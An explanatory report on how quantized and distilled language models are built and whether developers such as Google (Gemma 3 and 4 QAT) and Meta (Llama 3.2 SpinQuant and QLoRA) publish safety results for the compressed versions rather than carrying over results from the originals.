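# Whether compressed and officially quantized AI models are tested for safety before release

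## Compressed model releases and which version was safety-tested

A compressed language model is a version of an existing model that needs less memory, and often less computing power, than the original. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. A computer has to hold all of them in memory to produce text. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. In distillation, the developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Google and OpenAI have released quantized models, the Chinese company DeepSeek has released distilled ones, and volunteers publish quantized copies of many models whose weights anyone can download.

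Developers also test their models for safety, for example by checking whether a model refuses to help with a crime. But Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model that the developer evaluated. The copy's weights differ from the ones tested, so a safety result for the original model may not hold for the copy.

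### How quantization works

Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's downloadable models, has about 27 billion weights. At the original 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, they take up 54 GB. At 4 bits per weight, they would take up 13.5 GB. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025), Google's announcement of the compressed version, gives 14.1 GB, or about 4.2 bits per weight. Most of the extra 0.6 GB presumably holds scale factors, which the next example explains. The original is too large for a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, but the 4-bit version fits on one, with some room left for the data the model keeps about the ongoing conversation.

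The files that people download are somewhat larger than Google's figure. Willison's blog post *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (2025) listed 18 GB for the Ollama version and 16 GB for the MLX version. Ollama and MLX are programs for running models on a personal computer. Such tools often keep parts of a model at higher precision, which may account for the gap.

Four bits can distinguish sixteen values. In a common format called Q4_0 these are the whole numbers from −8 to 7, as Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, explains. The software cuts the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block one scale factor, which converts the whole numbers back into weights. A usual rule for N bits is

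Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where Δ is the scale factor and max|w| is the largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign. Suppose that the largest weight in a block is −0.80. Then Δ is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10, and every weight in the block has to move to one of the sixteen levels −0.80, −0.70 and so on up to 0.70. Five invented weights from such a block would come out like this:

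| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored number | Weight in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.57 | 5.7 | 6 | 0.60 | +0.03 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| −0.26 | −2.6 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

One large weight makes the steps coarse for its whole block, and the smallest weight in this example rounds to zero. Smaller blocks reduce the error but need more scale factors, and so more memory. One more bit halves the step size, and by the standard approximation that Kurt uses, this cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter.

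The last column of the table shows the rounding error. A tool with a different block size or rounding rule would leave different errors in the same five weights, so two 4-bit builds of one model made with different tools contain different numbers.

### Post-training quantization, quantization-aware training and distillation

Post-training quantization applies the rounding to a finished model. It needs no further training, though some methods need a small calibration set, a sample of text that the software runs through the model to see how the rounding affects its outputs. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that this typically takes a few thousand samples and a few hours of computing. The simplest builds need even less. With *quantize*, a tool from the llama.cpp community project for running language models on ordinary computers, one command turns a 16-bit file into a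 4-bit one. A page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, does the same without any installation. This is why so many 4-bit copies come from people other than the model's developer. The tool's makers warn of some loss of accuracy, which users normally measure by perplexity (how badly the model predicts a sample of text; lower is better) or by how far the copy's predictions differ from the original's, neither of which measures safety.

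In quantization-aware training (QAT), the developer continues training the model while software simulates low precision, so that the model loses less accuracy when its weights are actually rounded. Training relies on knowing how a tiny change in a weight alters the output, but a tiny change usually leaves a rounded weight the same, so QAT methods use an approximation for that step. The additional training is expensive for large models, which *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives as the reason most people quantize after training instead. Google's QAT run for Gemma 3 took about 5,000 steps and used the original model's output probabilities as the target. The developer of a QAT model has therefore changed the original weights twice, first by training them further and then by rounding them.

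In distillation, the developer trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. These outputs can be answers to a large number of prompts or the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The student takes less memory because it has fewer weights. A student with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, before any quantization, and the developer can still quantize it afterwards. The student's weights usually do not correspond one to one with the teacher's, so there is no rounding error to examine. What the student learns depends on its training examples, so it has little chance to learn refusals if the examples contain few of them.

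### Common formats

The usual names for 4-bit builds refer either to the format or to the method that produced the build. Q4_0 and Q4_K_M are formats within GGUF, the file type that llama.cpp uses. Q4_0 is the scheme in the worked example. Q4_K_M is more elaborate. It groups weights into super-blocks of 256, divides these into smaller groups with their own scale factors, and stores some parts of the model with more bits than others. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at roughly 4.5 bits per weight, while the developers of llama.cpp measured 4.89 on Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-weight model. Kaya gives 5.00 for smaller models.

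GPTQ and AWQ are methods for choosing the rounded values, and their results can be saved in the same file format as those of plain rounding. GPTQ rounds a table of weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the remaining columns to cancel as much as it can of the resulting error in the output on the calibration text. Frantar and colleagues used it to quantize a model of 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor.

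AWQ relies on the observation that 0.1% to 1% of the weights, those that multiply the largest inputs, matter far more than the rest. It multiplies these weights by some factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged but shrinks the rounding error. In the block above, doubling 0.04 gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.10 instead of zero. Halving the input then makes the effective weight 0.05, much closer to the original. Lin and colleagues tried this at 3 bits on OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. Plain rounding had raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54, and doubling the most important 1% of channels (groups of weights that share an input) lowered it to 11.92.

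MXFP4's levels are closer together near zero. Before scaling, a weight can be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, according to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026). Each block of 32 weights shares one 8-bit scale factor, which makes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits per block, or 4.25 bits per weight. The scale factor has to be a power of two, which is easy for hardware to apply but coarse. In *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023) converted Meta's early LLaMA-7B model without retraining it. Its perplexity rose from 9.5 to 27.2 when both the weights and the intermediate results were in MXFP4, and to about 11 when the weights were in MXFP4 but the intermediate results were kept at 6 or 8 bits. OpenAI built the rounding into the later stages of training for its two gpt-oss models, which store most of their weights in MXFP4, according to the *gpt-oss-120b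 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

"4-bit" is thus a rough label. The format catalogue *Golden Ruler* (2026) gives the example of NVIDIA's NVFP4, which shares its sixteen codes with MXFP4 but has blocks of 16 and a finer scale factor, so the same codes can decode to different weights. A reader needs the method and the format as well as the number of bits to know which build a test result belongs to.

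These builds appeal to most users because they lose so little performance. Kurt tested Llama 3.1 8B on five benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The original averaged 69.5. The Q4_K_M build averaged 69.2 at less than a third of the size, and the most heavily compressed 3-bit build averaged 65.5. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

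### Model cards, system cards and two kinds of safety test

Developers publish safety results mainly in model cards and system cards. The term "model card" comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), where it means a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives test results under various conditions, such as for different age groups or skin types. For a downloadable model, it is often the page next to the files. A system card describes a model together with other parts of a product, such as filters and other models, though usage varies. Anthropic uses the term for documents on a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. A system card may not give results for every component. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 was a product in which a router sent requests to a faster model or a reasoning model, with smaller models as a fallback. *Model Cards, System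 Cards, and Evaluation Reports* notes that OpenAI's system card concentrated its evaluation on particular models in that set.

These documents report two kinds of safety results. The first comes from behavioural tests, which measure what a model does by default. Testers calculate how often the model refuses harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its training to refuse), and harmless requests that look suspicious. The last rate shows whether the model refuses too much. Kaya used 562 harmful requests, 400 held-out jailbreak prompts and 250 plainly safe requests, among others.

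Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could give serious help to someone who wants to do harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Examples in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) include problems in virology, expert-level laboratory skills, and ways to evade screening of synthetic DNA orders. Some developers run such tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

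Compression affects capability and behaviour differently. Quantization rounds a model's weights, which removes information, so a developer can reasonably argue that the quantized copy will score no higher than the original on a capability test, or at least not much higher. The same argument doesn't work for behaviour, because rounding can make a model refuse either more or less often. With distillation, the teacher's score is also a less certain upper limit on the student's capability, since the student may already have been a capable model before it was trained on the teacher's examples.

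### What a developer can publish about a variant

A developer that releases a compressed variant has four options for its documentation:

1. Report the variant's own safety results. The developer has run the tests on the compressed weights and prints the figures, ideally beside those of the original.
2. State that it measured all results at the shipped precision. This suits a model that exists publicly only in a low-precision form. One sentence is enough, but without it a reader cannot tell which weights the figures describe.
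3. Print carried-over results. The variant's card contains safety figures from tests of the original. If the developer does not label them as such, a reader can easily take them for the variant's own.
4. Say nothing about the variant's safety.

When a compressed release comes with its own safety results or a clear statement of the precision tested, users have evidence about the weights they will run. Results carried over from the original model are only as reliable as the assumption that the compressed copy behaves the same way. A single model card can mix new and carried-over results, for instance by listing new capability scores for the 4-bit version next to safety results from the 16-bit one. Only official releases can fairly be judged this way, because developers cannot be expected to test every copy that other people make with one command.

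The fourth option needs careful reading because a developer's silence doesn't show whether it tested the 4-bit build. The company may have tested it, found nothing unusual and left the result out, or kept the result internal. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a comparison of developers' safety documents, suggests that the evidence most important to a release decision can remain unpublished. Model cards also often have gaps for more mundane reasons. A 2024 analysis of many cards, cited in *MetaGAI* (2026), found that the evaluation and limitations sections were often missing or incomplete. Careful researchers leave things out too. Kaya names several analyses that were in the study's registered plan but not in the paper, and readers know about the omission only because Kaya disclosed it.

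None of this is a reason to assume that the developer ran a test without reporting it. Outsiders can establish only that the developer reported no result. Whether or not a test took place, a company that wants to build the compressed copy into a product has no published figure to rely on.

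## Google's quantization-aware Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 releases

Google makes and publishes 4-bit versions of its Gemma models itself, so users can reasonably expect it to report safety results for them. It released quantization-aware versions of Gemma 3 in April 2025 and of Gemma 4 in June 2026, each time claiming that the 4-bit models stay close to the originals in quality. In the documentation for both, Google discusses safety but gives no figures and does not identify the weights it tested. For Gemma 3, the safety text most likely comes from the original model's card.

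### The training recipe for Gemma 3

Each Gemma 3 model comes in two forms. The pre-trained form (PT) has only learned to continue text. The instruction-tuned form (IT) has had further training to answer users and follow Google's content policies. On the download page for the 4-bit versions, Google strongly recommends the IT form.

Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) covers the QAT recipe in one paragraph. Together with the announcement by Yvinec and Culliton, it gives roughly these steps:

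1. Google makes a copy of the finished 16-bit model and trains only the copy. The original serves as the reference.
2. Both versions process the same text. The copy calculates with simulated low-precision weights.
3. At each position in the text, both versions assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training moves the copy's probabilities towards the original's.
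4. After about 5,000 training steps, Google rounds the copy's weights for good and saves them in a format such as Q4_0.

The usual way to measure the mismatch in step 3 is the cross-entropy

L = −Σ p(v) · ln q(v),

where p(v) is the probability that the original gives to token v, q(v) is the copy's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all tokens. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Ordinary training only rewards a model for predicting the token that actually comes next in the text. Here the copy also learns which other tokens the original considered likely. Google chose the training text to resemble the data from both pre-training and post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to behave as an assistant.

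The report lists three formats for the result: 4-bit weights with one scale factor per channel, 4-bit weights with one scale factor per block, and an 8-bit format. The 14.1 GB that Google advertised for the 27B model is the per-channel figure. The Q4_0 file that many people download uses blocks of 32 weights, for which the report gives 15.3 GB.

### What the perplexity figure covers

The only quality figure Yvinec and Culliton gave was that QAT reduced the "perplexity drop" by 54% when Google converted the model to Q4_0, as measured with llama.cpp. Lower perplexity is better, so "drop" must mean a drop in quality, which is a rise in perplexity. The comparison is presumably with plain rounding. To use invented numbers, if plain rounding raised perplexity from 10.00 to 10.50, QAT would raise it only to 10.23. The announcement doesn't say which text Google used or which of the four model sizes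 the figure refers to. It also doesn't give the actual perplexities, so readers can't tell how much quality was lost with either method.

For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position i. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick from ten equally likely tokens.

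Because perplexity is an average, it can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a text has two tokens. One model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.5. Both models have a perplexity of about 3.2, although their probabilities differ for both tokens.

The choice of test text matters even more. A chat model often settles on a refusal within the first few words of its answer, and a change in those words doesn't affect the score if the text contains no harmful requests. Perplexity can reveal that quantization has badly damaged a model, but it cannot show that the model still refuses harmful requests. Quality scores in general are a poor guide to whether it does.

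A volunteer's test of Google's later Gemma 4 31B model shows how little perplexity on Wikipedia, whether low or high, has to do with how a model answers users. The volunteer, whose model card appears on the site of the hosting company FriendliAI, used 80 Wikipedia documents with about 30,000 tokens in total. The QAT weights, still at 16 bits, had a perplexity of 682.4, which would be terrible for a model meant to continue encyclopaedia articles, although part of it may come from the test's set-up. Yet human raters liked the original model's answers enough to make it the highest-ranked open model of its type in June 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers side by side.

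The Gemma 3 announcement also includes Arena scores, in a chart titled "Chatbot Arena Elo Score - Gemma 3 QAT". Below the chart, Yvinec and Culliton explain that they used 16-bit precision for every model to keep the comparison fair. The human ratings are therefore for the 16-bit models, not the 4-bit models being announced.

### The safety section on the Gemma 3 card

Google published the Q4_0 version of the 27B model as gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf, with its own model card. In a short passage at the top about this version, Google states that QAT preserves "similar quality" to the 16-bit model and links to that model. Most of the rest of the card covers the Gemma 3 family as a whole.

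All the benchmark scores on the card come from pre-trained models, as column headings such as "Gemma 3 PT 27B" show, but the file offered for download is instruction-tuned. Scores for the two types can differ widely. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the card lists 50.0 for the pre-trained 27B model, while the technical report lists 89.0 for the instruction-tuned one, though with a different prompting method.

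The technical report, which came out a month before the QAT announcement, gives scores for the pre-trained 4B and 27B models on three tests of reading text in images (DocVQA, InfoVQA and TextVQA). All six scores are identical to those on the QAT card, so Google evidently copied the tables from the original release.

The safety section could still be new, so it needs a separate comparison. It covers tests in three areas: child safety, content safety (such as harassment, violence and hate speech) and representational harms (such as bias and stereotypes). Several teams tried to provoke violations of Google's policies. A group separate from the model's developers ran further tests with prompts it withheld from them, and reported the results to Google's Responsibility & Safety Council as part of the release review. Google ran all tests without safety filters and only in English. It found "minimal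 policy violations" and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, but does not give the violation rate, the number of prompts or the numerical precision of the models tested.

The half-precision card has much the same content. A copy that Hugging Face has stored since March 2025, before the QAT announcement, introduces the benchmarks with the same sentence and has the same "PT" columns. Novita AI's *google gemma 3 27b it*, a hosting company's summary of the half-precision card, lists the same three safety areas and the same improvement over earlier models. The technical report describes the safety tests differently but is no more precise:

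| | QAT card | Half-precision card | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Pre-trained models | The same scores | Pre-trained and instruction-tuned models |
| Safety topics | Child safety, content safety, representational harms | The same three | Six policy areas; knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Safety result | "minimal policy violations"; major improvements | Major improvements over earlier models | Violation rate "significantly low overall" |

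According to the report, human raters judged the answers of "our IT models" to many artificial hostile prompts. The phrase could include the 4-bit versions, since they are also instruction-tuned (IT) and the same report describes how Google made them. But Google gives no separate result for them, and the safety section doesn't mention quantization.

The card's wording doesn't show which weights Google tested either, because Google reuses it across releases. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has almost the same sentence about minimal policy violations "across all model sizes", for a different generation of models. Given the copied benchmarks and the matching safety areas, the safety text on the QAT card most likely reports carried-over results without labeling them as such. But Google may have tested the 4-bit models before release and kept the old text.

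Google's *Model Page* for Gemma 2, an earlier card, gave numerical results from public safety benchmarks. The three instruction-tuned models scored between 8.16 and 8.84 on RealToxicity, which measures how toxic a model's continuations of a text are, and between 83.20 and 88.58 on one part of BBQ, a test for social bias. Neither benchmark measures refusals, but anyone could repeat them on a 4-bit copy and compare the scores, which is not possible when a card gives only the phrase "minimal policy violations".

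### Gemma 4 and its 2-bit parts

Google announced the QAT versions of Gemma 4 about two months after the originals. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* lists Q4_0 builds for all five sizes, from E2B, which is small enough for a phone, to 31B. The two smallest models, E2B and E4B, also come in a mobile format. According to Google's documentation, E2B needs 11.4 GB at 16 bits per weight, 2.9 GB in Q4_0, and about 1.1 GB in the mobile format.

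To make the model this small, Google stores parts of it with 2 bits per weight, which allows only four levels. By the rounding rule in the earlier example, a block whose largest weight in magnitude is −0.80 would have the levels −0.80, −0.40, 0 and 0.40, so the weights 0.57 and 0.33 would both become 0.40. QAT can help the model adapt to this rounding, but the errors are much larger than at 4 bits.

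Google describes the 2-bit parts only as those that "generate tokens". leok7v, a volunteer who converted the mobile E2B model to another file type while keeping its stored numbers, lists how many bits different parts use in *Model Card for gemma-4-E2B-it (QAT, GGUF)*. The attention parts, which relate the words of a text to one another, use 4 bits. The feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, use 4 bits in the first 15 of the model's 35 layers and 2 bits in the other 20. The output projection also uses 2 bits. It turns the model's internal state into probabilities for every token of an answer, including the first word of a refusal.

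The mobile format also rounds the model's intermediate results to 8 bits. Google fixes the scale for this rounding during training so that the phone doesn't have to calculate it for each input. A fixed scale has to suit typical text, and the software cuts off values that exceed its range. Jailbreaks often contain unusual text. It is unknown whether they push more values out of range, but the possibility is a reason to test the mobile build separately instead of relying on results for Q4_0.

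The announcement doesn't mention safety. Google writes there that QAT gives better results than plain rounding and that the 2-bit parts save storage "without making the model less smart". In its documentation, Google says the QAT models perform "nearly identically" to the originals, and in the technical report it claims "minimal impact on quality". It gives no score for any of these claims, not even a relative one like the 54% for Gemma 3. Google explains that training simulates quantization but doesn't say, as it did for Gemma 3, how many steps the training took or whether the target was the original model's probabilities.

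The Gemma 4 report contains results for one quantized component, the part of E2B and E4B that processes sound. Google shrank it from 390 MB in the previous generation to 87 MB, and the report lists this size next to translation and transcription scores, which suggests that Google measured them with the compressed component in place. Google can therefore produce and publish results for compressed models when it wants to show that they work.

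### Safety information for the Gemma 4 builds

These builds have many users. The *gemma 4 e4b qat* download page for LM Studio, a program that runs models on personal computers, showed 8.4 million downloads by early September 2026.

Another volunteer copied Google's QAT card for Gemma 4 into a model card on FriendliAI's site. In this copy, Google states that Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as its proprietary Gemini models. Google mentions automated and human tests, but the copy doesn't include results or name the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) that was tested. The volunteer may have shortened the text. For comparison, the half-precision model's card, Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B*, has a table of benchmark scores for the instruction-tuned models.

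The technical report adds that Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 3 and keeps "unjustified refusals low", again without numbers. The report appeared in July 2026, after the QAT release, and has a separate section on the QAT models. Its claims about "all model sizes" do not necessarily cover those models, because a model's size is its number of weights, which is the same for the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 31B.

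The volunteer's card also reproduces Google's card, including its safety section, for a build Google did not make. Google publishes its QAT weights in a version from before the final rounding so that people can convert them to other formats. The volunteer converted the 26B model to NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, which Google had not trained it for. NVIDIA's own NVFP4 build keeps the attention parts at 16 bits. The volunteer compressed these too, which saved about 2 GB, and expected a quality loss of 1–3% based on reports about a smaller model. Because Google's text appears directly below the description of this conversion, a hurried reader could easily conclude that Google had tested the build.

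Another, more careful volunteer rounded Gemma 4 12B to 4 bits without calibration text or training and published it with a card on FriendliAI's site. The card's "Evaluation" entry is "None". The volunteer expects a larger loss of quality than with Google's QAT build and tells readers to treat all published Gemma 4 scores as describing the 16-bit model. This notice took two sentences and no testing, and Google could put the same notice on its own cards or publish results instead.

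Other outside work on 4-bit Gemma models has focused on quality. PyTorch's *gemma 3 12b it INT4* compares a 4-bit build with the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as a "sanity check". *QUASAR* (2026), a paper on improving QAT, cites several of Google's Gemma 4 builds, along with benchmarks for knowledge, programming and long documents.

### Does QAT preserve refusals?

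Google has a good argument that its 4-bit models should behave like the originals. Plain rounding changes the weights without correcting any resulting change in behaviour. Quantization-aware training (QAT), at least as Google used it for Gemma 3, teaches the model to match the original's probabilities for every next token, including the tokens in refusals. If the training text includes harmful requests, the 4-bit model therefore learns to refuse them as often as the original does. The text probably included some, because Google matched it to its post-training data.

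For dangerous capabilities, Google also follows a rule in its Gemma 3 report that thoroughly testing a more capable model is often enough assurance for less capable ones. Its documentation describes lower-precision models as generally less capable. Google found that Gemma 3 had little knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and quantization is unlikely to have added any. But the rule doesn't cover whether a quantized model still refuses harmful requests.

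The first argument depends on how closely the copy matches the original on safety-relevant prompts. Training minimises the average mismatch across all the text, and harmful requests may make up a tiny part of it. Even a very close match can change an answer when the original was almost equally likely to refuse or comply. Suppose the original starts its answer to a jailbreak with a refusal 52% of the time and with compliance 48% of the time, while the 4-bit model does so 49% and 51% of the time. The cross-entropy rises by only about 0.002, which would hardly register in training. But software that always picks the most likely token would now get a harmful answer instead of a refusal. With the random sampling that Google recommends for Gemma 4, the refusal rate on this prompt would fall by three percentage points. Clear-cut requests are much less sensitive to small shifts, so any loss of safety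 should show up mainly in jailbreaks and borderline cases.

The weights for a proper test are already public. Google offers the original, the QAT weights before rounding and the finished Q4_0 build, and llama.cpp's tool can round the original directly. Running the same prompts on all four would separate the possible causes:

| Version | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | Baseline |
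| QAT weights before rounding, 16-bit | Effect of the additional training |
| QAT weights in Q4_0 | Effect of training and rounding together |
| Original rounded directly to Q4_0 | Whether QAT preserves refusals better than plain rounding |

For the smallest Gemma 4 models, the mobile build would be a fifth version. Testers should add prompts in other languages to the usual behavioural tests in English, because Google tested Gemma 3's safety only in English, although the model supports more than 140 languages.

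Testers should also report how many individual answers changed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the original model alone refuses 40 and the Q4_0 build alone refuses 10. The refusal rate has then fallen by 3 points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 4.4). If 25 answers changed in each direction, the rate would stay the same even though the model now responds differently to one prompt in 20. If almost no answers changed, Google's argument would have strong support. Google is in the best position to check, because it already has the held-out prompts and human raters from its tests of Gemma 3.

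## Meta's quantized Llama 3.2 models and compressed Llama Guard

Like Google, Meta quantizes some of its own models. In October 2024 it released 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, two chat models small enough for phones. Meta published scores for both the 4-bit versions and the originals on a dozen benchmarks, far more than Google did for Gemma. It claimed the 4-bit versions were as safe as its other models but gave no figure to support this. Yet a month earlier, Meta had published safety figures before and after compression for another model, the content filter Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4.

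### Two methods for the 4-bit models

Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024) describes two versions of each model, both in the same format. Most weights are stored in 4 bits, with one scale factor per block of 32. The embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output layer are stored in 8 bits. The software also rounds intermediate results to 8 bits, using a new scale for each token, whereas Google fixed the scale in advance for its mobile Gemma 4 models.

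Meta calls the first method QLoRA. It combines QAT with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds two small tables of trainable numbers, B and A, to a large table of weights. The model then calculates with

W_q + B·A,

where W_q is the rounded table. A table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns holds about 4.2 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together hold only 65,536 numbers. Meta can therefore keep them at 16 bits at little cost in memory, and training can use them to correct errors that rounding left behind. The method has four steps:

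1. Meta takes the 16-bit model as it was after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers.
2. It runs another full round of supervised fine-tuning, this time with simulated rounding.
3. It freezes the weights, adds the LoRA tables and trains only these on example answers.
4. It trains the weights and the LoRA tables together with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely.

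The second method, SpinQuant, works on a finished model. It reduces the coarse rounding that one large weight causes in its block. SpinQuant multiplies the weights by a rotation matrix R, which mixes the values so that none stands out, and rotates the inputs x to match. Before rounding, the output stays the same because the two rotations cancel out (RᵀR = I):

W·x = (W·Rᵀ)·(R·x).

Take four invented weights, the largest of which is −0.80. Direct rounding to 4 bits needs a step of 0.10. A suitable rotation spreads the large weight over all four positions, so that the largest value is −0.44 and the step shrinks to 0.055. The last column shows the weights that the model in effect uses once the rotated inputs have undone the rotation:

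| Original weight | Rounded directly | After rotation | Rotated, then rounded | Weight in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.80 |
| −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.385 | 0.03 |
| −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.42 | −0.44 | −0.08 |

Direct rounding turns two of the small weights into zero, while rotation keeps all of them close to their original values.

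SpinQuant learns which rotation works best. According to ModelCloud's *Llama3.2 1B Instruct*, a copy of Meta's updated model card, Meta adjusted the rotation 100 times on 800 samples of Wikipedia text and then applied GPTQ with 128 samples from the same source. For the 1B model, this took 1.7 hours of GPU time, compared with about 1,300 for QLoRA and 370,000 for training the original model.

The choice of method could affect refusals. Both steps of the SpinQuant procedure use Wikipedia articles, which contain no chatbot refusals, so neither step checks whether the model still refuses. QLoRA uses the same post-training data as the original models, presumably including Meta's safety examples. However, a QLoRA model branches off before the original's last preference training and then goes through its own, so it is not simply a compressed copy of the released 16-bit model. Google trained its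 4-bit Gemma 3 to match the finished original's probabilities, but Meta describes no such step. Two models trained separately on the same data can differ in which borderline requests they refuse.

### Savings and benchmark scores

Meta compared the quantized models with the originals on a OnePlus 12, an Android phone. On average, the quantized models wrote text 2.5 times as fast and processed prompts 4.2 times as fast, which Meta summarises as a speed-up of 2 to 4 times. Their files were 56% smaller, and they used 41% less memory while running. The 1B model, for example, shrank from 2,358 MB to 1,083 MB with SpinQuant and 1,127 MB with QLoRA. The LoRA tables probably account for most of the difference between the two quantized sizes.

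Storing every weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would save almost 75% of the space. Much of the shortfall comes from the parts stored in 8 bits, such as the 1B model's embedding table, which alone has about 263 million entries, roughly a fifth of the model's weights.

The updated card has columns for both quantized versions in its benchmark tables. A further column covers plain rounding, which Meta included only for comparison and did not release. These are the English-language table's scores for the 1B model, with simple averages added for both sizes:

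| Benchmark | Original | Plain rounding | SpinQuant | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 49.3 | 43.3 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| Open-rewrite (rewriting text) | 41.6 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.2 |
| TLDR9+ (summaries) | 16.8 | 14.9 | 16.7 | 16.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.5 | 51.5 | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.4 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 46.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 30.6 | 20.5 | 25.3 | 31.0 |
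| ARC-C (science questions) | 59.4 | 54.3 | 57.0 | 60.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 27.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 | 41.5 |
| BFCL V2 (use of software tools) | 25.7 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 23.7 |
| Nexus (use of software tools) | 13.5 | 5.2 | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 24.5 | 13.7 | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Average, 1B | 36.1 | 29.5 | 33.1 | 35.7 |
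| Average, 3B | 55.5 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 54.5 |

Meta also reports MMLU scores for the quantized models in Portuguese, Spanish, Italian, German, French, Hindi and Thai. It lists "N/A" for three long-document tests because the quantized models handle only about 8,000 tokens at a time, compared with 128,000 for the originals. None of the benchmarks tests refusals or any other safety behaviour.

QLoRA recovers most of the performance that plain rounding loses, but the averages hide uneven changes across skills. The 1B QLoRA model gained 2.1 points in school mathematics and lost 3.9 in following instructions. SpinQuant lost only 1.1 points in following instructions but almost 10 on one of the tool-use tests. If the effect differs this much between ordinary skills, a good average is weak evidence about whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

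### Safety claims without figures

In its announcement, Meta describes its standards for the release, writing that the quantized models "apply the same quality and safety requirements" as the originals. It also makes a claim about how the models behave, that they are faster and smaller "while maintaining quality and safety". Meta makes a stronger claim on its documentation page, *Llama 3.2*, where it says the quantized models have "the same levels of trust and safety as other models in the Llama collection" because it trained and evaluated them with its own data and frameworks.

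That reason fits the QLoRA models better than the SpinQuant ones, since Meta lists not needing access to the training data as an advantage of SpinQuant. The comparison with the whole Llama collection is also hard to reconcile with the model card, where Meta warns that systems built on small models have a "different alignment profile and safety/helpfulness tradeoff" from larger ones. A claim of equal safety needs at least one safety measurement on each side of the comparison, but the announcement and the documentation contain none. The "performance data" mentioned in the documentation are the benchmark, speed and size figures above.

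The card has a long section on safety, but it contains no refusal rate or other test result, and no part of it names a numerical precision:

| Topic | Models that Meta names | Reason given for applying the tests to Llama 3.2 1B and 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial test sets | "Llama models" combined with Meta's filters | None |
| Red-teaming (experts trying to provoke harmful answers) | None | None |
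| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | The small models are less capable derivatives |
| Child safety | Llama 3 | None |
| Cyberattacks | Llama 3.1 405B | The small models are less capable |

Meta almost certainly wrote the model card's safety section before it released the quantized models. A copy of the card without any quantized columns, hosted by the open-model developer NousResearch, has the same safety section. For the new release, Meta added the benchmark columns, speed measurements, computing time and a description of both quantization methods, but left the safety section unchanged.

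Meta's argument that results from large models apply to small ones is reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 300 times as many weights as the 1B model, and rounding the smaller model's weights is very unlikely to make it as capable. Like Google's similar rule for Gemma 3, the argument doesn't cover refusals. The child-safety tests are also partly about behaviour, since they look at what a model is willing to produce, and Meta doesn't explain how their results apply to the small models, quantized or not.

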